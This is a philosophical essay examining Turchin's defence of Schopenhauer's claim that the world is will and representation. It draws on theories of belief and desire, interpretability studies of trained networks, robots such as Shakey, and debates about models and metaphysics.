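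If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading the code works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. A brain has no such labels, so an investigator needs some other way to recognise a belief or a goal.

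Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopping list with a record of what someone has bought. If butter is on the list but margarine is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake, but if butter is on the record, the record is wrong. Beliefs are like the record because they are meant to match the world, while desires are like the list because the world is to be made to match them. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* describes the difference in terms of the part that makes a sign and the part that uses it. The maker's job is to make a description match the world, and the user's job is to make the world match an instruction.

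In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith turned this into a claim about causes. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it tends to remain and to move the person to bring it about. An investigator could apply the same test to a room controller without knowing which number in its memory is the temperature estimate and which is the target. If she changes the estimate from 20.4 degrees to 25, the next few readings will bring it back down. If she changes the target from 22 to 25, it will stay there and the room will get warmer.

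The test gives an unclear result for the cruise control that follows another car. Its set speed changes whenever the gap does, as an estimate would, but the throttle also changes the car's speed to match the set speed, as it would for a goal. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that many natural signals likewise both describe a situation and direct a response to it. A hen's food call describes the situation, because it works properly only if there is food, and directs her chicks, because its job is to bring them to the food. Millikan thinks the call leads straight to the action, and that the chick is unlikely to infer what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat.

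Millikan considers states that both describe and direct more primitive than beliefs and desires, not combinations of the two. An animal can't use a pure description or a pure goal unless it can combine them, so it needs some power of inference before it benefits from keeping them apart. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there. Yet the bees ignore a dance that indicates a spot they know to be in the middle of a lake, which suggests that they check it against a mental map. Millikan replies that a mark for nectar on the map would itself both describe and direct if the bees' only use for it were to fly there.

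She suspects that human intentions are also two-way states. Someone who intends to take the slow train already has a representation that guides them to the station. To make other plans, they also need to know where they will be at ten o'clock, and it would be wasteful for the brain to store the same thing twice. If she is right, this would help explain why philosophers disagree about whether an intention belongs with beliefs or desires. Turchin's division would then fit only part of a person's mind, and it might not fit the oldest part.

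Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan's general theory of content, together with her claim about simple signals, implies that every representation both describes the world and directs action. That would remove the contrast that made such two-way states interesting. The objection may be a problem for her theory of content, but it doesn't affect the cruise control, whose set speed responds to the gap and controls the throttle whatever gives a state its meaning.

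One also needs to distinguish a goal from a mere cause of movement. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, denies that the nerve cells in the spine that make muscles contract represent a command, since they produce the same effect every time. She requires that a state be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Activity in a monkey's premotor cortex meets this requirement because it can lead to grasping with different fingers and from different starting positions. So does a person's intention to get a missing ingredient for dinner, since they may go to a shop or ask a neighbour. Small changes in the state must also make corresponding changes in the outcome, which excludes brain activity that merely keeps someone balanced while they throw a ball.

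An investigator can test this by blocking one route and seeing whether the agent takes another. Shakey's task sentence passes this test easily, because the planner would look for another door if somebody closed the first. A thermostat's set point is a borderline case, because turning the dial by one degree changes the room's temperature by about one degree, but the set point can work only through the heating.

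### Inside trained networks

Researchers can record and change every number in an artificial neural network, which allows tests that nobody could perform on a brain. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They reported in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that they could read the board position from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the network's predictions changed accordingly. Studies like this use a probe, a small program that learns to translate activity into, say, board squares. Richens and colleagues warn that this can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or the two together.

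Goals have been harder to isolate. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes on a screen to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network seemed to have more than one goal. They found eleven channels of activity that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing them.

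It is hard to say whether the intervention changed what the network knew or what it wanted. A mouse that wrongly believes the cheese is in an empty square takes the same path as a mouse that wants to go to that square, so the trade-off between Ann and Ben appears again inside the network. The channels look like a two-way state, as one might expect if the network used the cheese's position only to get there.

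In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found something closer to a plan in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had built a planning procedure into the network. The researchers could tell from its activity which way it would push boxes later in the game, and when they changed that activity, the network carried out a different plan. The activity therefore both predicts and causes what the network does, much as Millikan suggested for human intentions.

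Designers can still divide an agent into two parts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, and compares two ways of using them. One keeps the world model separate from the agent, and the other trains a single system to both predict and decide. In the second design, we can't tell from the system's abilities whether it has separate parts for predicting and deciding.

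To find such parts in the maze network, researchers could train a similar network to reach the cheese or avoid it, depending on a signal. Activity that represents the cheese's position should then stay the same when the signal changes, while activity that represents the goal should change with the signal but not with the cheese's position.

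## From working machines to a theory of what the world is

Even if Turchin is right that every agent, human or artificial, consists of an information device and a decision maker, rocks, rivers and stars have neither part. Schopenhauer's formula covers them too, because he used "will" for something much broader than a part that keeps goals and chooses.

### The blind man and the lame man

Schopenhauer began with the human body. When a woman raises her arm, she can watch it move as she would watch any other object, but she also knows the movement from within, as something she wills. In *The World As Will And Idea* (Schopenhauer, 1909), whose translators used "idea" for what Turchin calls representation, he holds that the movement and the act of will are the same event, known in two ways. He extended this to the whole body, and described teeth, throat and bowels as hunger in visible form.

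He then reasoned from the body to the rest of nature. We know other objects only from outside. If they have an inner nature, he argued, it must be the same as ours, since "Besides will and idea nothing is known to us or thinkable." On this view, will makes a seed sprout, a crystal form, a magnet turn north and a stone fall. He thought it insane to suppose that the stone has a motive for falling, because motives require knowledge, which accompanies will only in animals and people. He used "will" to name a whole genus after its most familiar species, much as people call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. He preferred the word to "force" because we get the concept of force from watching causes and effects, but know will directly.

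The argument is weak where it extends from human beings to other things. We have some reason to think that other people are like us within, since they have similar bodies and behave in similar ways, but a stone resembles us in neither respect. The only remaining support is that we can't think of anything else the stone's inner nature could be. That is poor evidence, because a chemist in 1800 couldn't have thought of nuclear fusion as the source of the sun's heat. Schopenhauer compared the sceptic who doubts that anything outside himself is real to a small frontier fortress that nobody can capture but an army can safely pass, because its garrison can never come out. Even if he was right to set this doubt aside, that lets us assume only that the stone has an inner nature, not that this nature is will.

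In a supplementary chapter, available in English on Project Gutenberg, Schopenhauer argues that will is primary and in itself unconscious, while the intellect is a function of the brain. Animals have brains, like claws or wings, because these serve what they will. An insect wills as completely as a person does, but it wills different things because its intellect presents it with fewer motives. Schopenhauer thought the best image for the relationship between will and intellect was a strong blind man carrying a lame man who can see.

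According to Schopenhauer, this will has no final aim. The Early Modern Texts edition of his book titles two of its sections "Will as blind" and "Will as purposeless". A single act has a purpose, such as catching a train to get to an interview, and motives explain why someone wants a particular thing at a particular time. But he holds that motives never explain why the person wills at all.

### Where the decision maker fits

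Turchin's decision maker keeps goals and selects the means to reach them. Schopenhauer gave most of the work of selecting means to the intellect. In his account, the intellect may have to work through a mass of data to find which of two options better suits the will. The will rests in the meantime, then comes in like a sultan entering his council and approves or disapproves. In the travel program, the intellect would therefore list journeys, make predictions and add up totals, whereas Turchin assigned the adding up and comparing to the will.

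Turchin and Schopenhauer also differ about where movement comes from. In Schopenhauer's image, the blind man does all the walking, and Schopenhauer held that muscles are an appearance of will just as decisions are. In a robot, the battery and motors produce the movement. Turchin could leave them out because he was describing an intellect, but Schopenhauer considered the intellect secondary and the source of activity fundamental. A decision maker with a flat battery still has its goal but lacks the blind man's strength.

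An engineer could build something closer to Schopenhauer's picture by preventing the travel program's planner from reading L, the number that sets how much lateness matters. The planner could only submit two journeys at a time to a sealed box containing L and learn which one ranks higher. If the box ranks the slow train above the bus, the planner can infer that L is above 23. If it also ranks the slow train above the express, L must be below 167, and further comparisons would narrow the range. Schopenhauer similarly compared the intellect to a chemist who applies a reagent and waits to see what happens. In his example, a man who has eagerly entered into a contract persuades himself that he is still content with it, and is astonished at his relief when the other side breaks it.

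The sealed box reproduces this part of the doctrine quite well. But its fixed preference is closer to what Schopenhauer called a person's character than to the aimless will behind all characters. Engineers also need not suppose that the same will is at work in the box's metal.

### What a working model can prove

Two years after their paper about purpose, Rosenblueth and Wiener discussed the use of models in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945). They thought that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to understand without abstraction. Abstraction replaces that part with a model of similar but simpler structure, so every useful model is partial. They joked about the alternative, a complete model, in a line quoted by Today in Science History: "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat."

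Because a model is partial, its success supports only some of its features. *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks, 2018) discusses Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an example from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in 1943 that thought works by modelling reality. The machine used pulleys and levers to add several regular oscillations, giving the height of the sea. The largest usually come from the moon, with a period of about 12.4 hours, and the sun, with a period of 12. Suppose at some port they raise the water by up to 2 metres and 0.7 metres respectively. When they coincide, high tide is 2.7 metres above the average level, and when they oppose each other it is only 1.3. Because their periods differ, the highest tides recur about every 15 days. The machine's success is good evidence that the tide combines such oscillations, but not that the sea combines them by a similar mechanism.

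A working machine shows that its design is sufficient for what it does, which refutes any claim that the task requires something the machine lacks. In the 1990s Barbara Webb built a robot to investigate how a female cricket finds a singing male. Many biologists had supposed that the female must first recognise the song of her species and then separately locate it. Webb's robot had no separate recogniser. The circuit that turned it towards a sound responded properly only to sounds with the right rhythm, so the robot approached the right song and ignored others. This showed that a cricket could manage without a separate recogniser, but biologists still had to examine crickets to find out whether they do.

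The idea that we understand what we can make dates back at least to 1710, when Giambattista Vico argued that we can fully know only what we have made ourselves. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts that show both the appeal and the limits of this idea. One cart has two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the cart turns towards the lamp and rushes at it, and an onlooker would probably call it aggressive. Braitenberg remarked that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out a machine's structure from its behaviour. Builders avoid the harder problem with their own carts, but they face it when they claim that an animal works the same way.

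To support that stronger claim, a model has to predict something its builders did not put into it. Wiener and Bigelow, for example, asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people oscillate like a controller that corrects too strongly. He immediately described the kind of tremor that kept Wiener's patient from picking up a cigarette. His answer made it more likely that the nervous system actually uses feedback.

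The two-part model similarly predicts that an injury could remove a person's will to act and leave their knowledge largely intact. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who fit this fairly well, with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. They would sit for hours doing nothing and reported that their minds were blank, but they did well on intelligence tests and could act normally when someone prompted them. Such cases are better evidence than any number of robots for Turchin's second step, in which people find both parts in themselves.

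Working machines such as Shakey don't support Turchin's last step, from agents to the nature of the world, because they are evidence about people. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that many scientific models represent a selected part or aspect of the world, called the target. In a 1965 definition that Podnieks quotes, Marvin Minsky calls an object a model of something to the extent that an observer can use it to answer questions about that thing. An observer might use Shakey to answer questions about how an agent could fetch a box, but not to find out what a glacier is. To get from Shakey to the glacier, Turchin needs a further premise that both have the same inner nature. Schopenhauer tried to supply that premise with his analogy from the body, but building Shakey doesn't strengthen the analogy.

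### Builders who copied common sense

Even as evidence about minds, the machines may count for less than Turchin thought. People distinguished beliefs from desires long before computers existed. McCarthy's airport program contained a sentence about what the traveller wants because McCarthy was trying to program common sense, and the designers of belief-desire-intention systems took their categories from philosophers who had analysed ordinary talk about the mind. If engineers built two-part machines because they already thought of themselves as having two parts, it is not surprising that the machines match how people understand themselves.

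A working two-part machine is weaker evidence that minds have two parts if builders tend to copy the design from common sense. Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident that minds have two parts, and that a builder with no preconceptions would arrive at a working two-part machine 90 per cent of the time if minds have two parts and 30 per cent if they don't. Seeing one such machine should raise the person's confidence to 75 per cent. Now suppose that nine builders in ten copy common sense and produce a two-part machine either way. The chance of seeing one is then 99 per cent if minds have two parts and 93 per cent if they don't, so the person's confidence should rise only to about 52 per cent.

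This exaggerates the problem slightly, because copying does not guarantee success. For centuries inventors copied birds by building flapping wings, and their machines did not fly. Shakey did fetch its boxes, so the common-sense division must at least be workable. The problem is also smaller for control theory, since mathematicians proved that an ideal controller can keep estimation separate from choice. But their problem already included an unknown state and an objective to minimise. They showed that someone who starts with this division can keep it, but they did not discover it in a machine that nobody had divided.

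### Inside and outside the machine

On the Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin writes that an observer who deciphers a person's brain signals can infer that the person has a will only by analogy with the observer's own. He also wrote that, for an observer, another agent's will is only a representation. The same seems to apply to a machine's decision maker. Shakey's programmers could print out the robot's task, follow its search for a plan and change either one. By Turchin's account of other people, everything the programmers inspected was representation.

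Schopenhauer would have faced an awkward choice about how to interpret Shakey's decision maker. If it is Shakey's will, then an outsider can examine a will as closely as any other machine part, and will is not a thing-in-itself in his sense. If it is only how a will looks from outside, then the engineers built that appearance and had to assume there was a will behind it. They would have needed the same assumption if the machine had failed. Schopenhauer would have had to take the second option, because he held that the will itself is outside space and time, and the decision maker sits in a particular cabinet.

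Turchin could accept this and claim only that a person's will would look like a decision maker to someone examining that person's brain. The machines would then help him describe how will appears to an observer. But the formula was supposed to mean that the world is something besides representation, and the only evidence for that is still what each person knows from within.

### Atoms and goals

Turchin supposed that there is an agent behind each radioactive decay. This agent makes a choice but has no goal and no information, and shares only the word "choice" with Shakey's decision maker. The word "will" therefore changes meaning during the argument. In the premise about machines, it refers to a part that keeps goals and uses information to reach them. For the conclusion to apply to the whole world, it must refer to something that an atom or a falling stone also has.

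Schopenhauer dealt with this more openly, by removing knowledge and motives from the concept of will before he applied it to stones. But engineers build the features he removed, so making a device that stores a destination can't be evidence for a will that has no destination.

Turchin may have changed "will" to "action" to avoid the problem, since stones and atoms plainly take part in events. He also suggested that physics might support the change. Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, has the units of what physicists call action, energy multiplied by time, and Turchin asked whether this might be a sign that action is more fundamental than space, time or matter. He admitted that the shared word could be a misleading coincidence, and it probably is. Angular momentum, a measure of rotational motion, has the same units, so the same argument would equally support treating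 rotation as fundamental.

### What it is like to choose

Turchin's claim that there is nothing beyond knowledge and will is easier to accept for the travel program than for the woman who uses it. A list of the program's data, its L and its rules would leave out nothing that anyone would call its mind. A similar list for the woman could include the weight of 300 she gives lateness on the morning of an interview, but it would not obviously include her anxiety or how the coffee on the platform tastes to her. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature, and that an objective description of how it works leaves this out.

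Schopenhauer counted fear, hope, joy and grief among the movements of the will, together with everything else that directly makes up our well-being or suffering, so his formula arguably includes anxiety. Turchin replaces this will with a decision maker that might rank outcomes without feeling anything, and claims that nothing is lost.

Many philosophers would defend Turchin here. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued that once we have explained all the ways a brain takes in information and uses it to guide behaviour, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. That may be right, but Turchin can't easily borrow the argument, because Turchin's case for Schopenhauer begins with an observer who has deciphered every signal and still misses something that the person knows from within. He therefore needs to explain why a complete outside account could leave out the will but not the taste of coffee.

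### Metaphysics as a way to build models

These objections treat "the world is will and representation" as a statement that evidence should make more or less probable. Turchin understood such statements differently. *The meaning of metaphysics*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, explains that metaphysics traditionally tries to reach past nature as we perceive it to the true nature of things. In a dialogue on the same site, Turchin says that an expression has meaning for him because he can use it as an instrument for making models and so generating predictions. By this standard, the formula proposes a starting point and means very little until somebody builds something with it.

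Turchin proposed to start from actions. A sensation, for instance, is an interaction between a subject and an object, and the brain constructs its picture of things from many such events. He thought physics should likewise construct space and time from something more basic instead of taking them as given. Cybernetics seemed to him a natural model because it leaves out matter and energy and studies how actions such as communication and control depend on one another. Joslyn, Turchin and their fellow editor Heylighen called their philosophy constructive because it looks for the essence of a thing in the process that creates its organisation.

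This is his best defence. It explains why he cared so much about what people had managed to build, and it makes the complaint about deduction irrelevant, since nobody deduces a starting point. It also means that his metaphysics fails by its own standard if models that start from actions never predict anything.

Physicists have tried something like what Turchin had in mind. In 1987 Luca Bombelli, Rafael Sorkin and two colleagues proposed causal set theory, which begins with separate events and a record of which ones can influence which others. If A can influence B, B can influence C, and C can influence D, the events form a chain. The theory takes the longest chain between two events as a measure of the time between them, so it obtains duration by counting instead of assuming it. Experiments have not confirmed the theory. Its events do not need agents, and nothing in it chooses, so any success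 would support Turchin's "action" but not the will that he thought action reveals.

The defence works less well for the machines. A starting point is supported by what people build from it, and Shakey's designers started from formal logic, not Schopenhauer. A materialist and a follower of Schopenhauer could have built the same robot from the same diagrams. To support the formula, somebody would have to use it to design a machine, or to predict how one behaves, in a way that people with other starting points had missed.

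Turchin also wanted his starting points to be more than useful. He argued that if a theory starts by treating certain things as real, and experiments support it, we can be as certain that those things exist as we are that an apple is in a bowl. Sadi Carnot's work on heat engines gives a reason to doubt this. In 1824 he worked out that the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it runs, reasoning from the theory that heat is an indestructible fluid called caloric. Engineers still rely on his conclusion, but caloric doesn't exist. Turchin could say that his certainty was always provisional and would lapse when a better theory came along, but he would then have to say the same about will and action.

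Turchin was drawn to Schopenhauer's answer about the thing-in-itself, which seemed more like a revelation the more he thought about it, but his defence of the formula gives it only provisional support. If the formula is a proposal for building models, other proposals may turn out equally fruitful, and people can use different ones for different purposes. Schopenhauer thought he had found out what a falling stone is in itself, while Turchin's defence only allows him to recommend will as a starting point for modelling the stone, and physicists already predict its fall without it.
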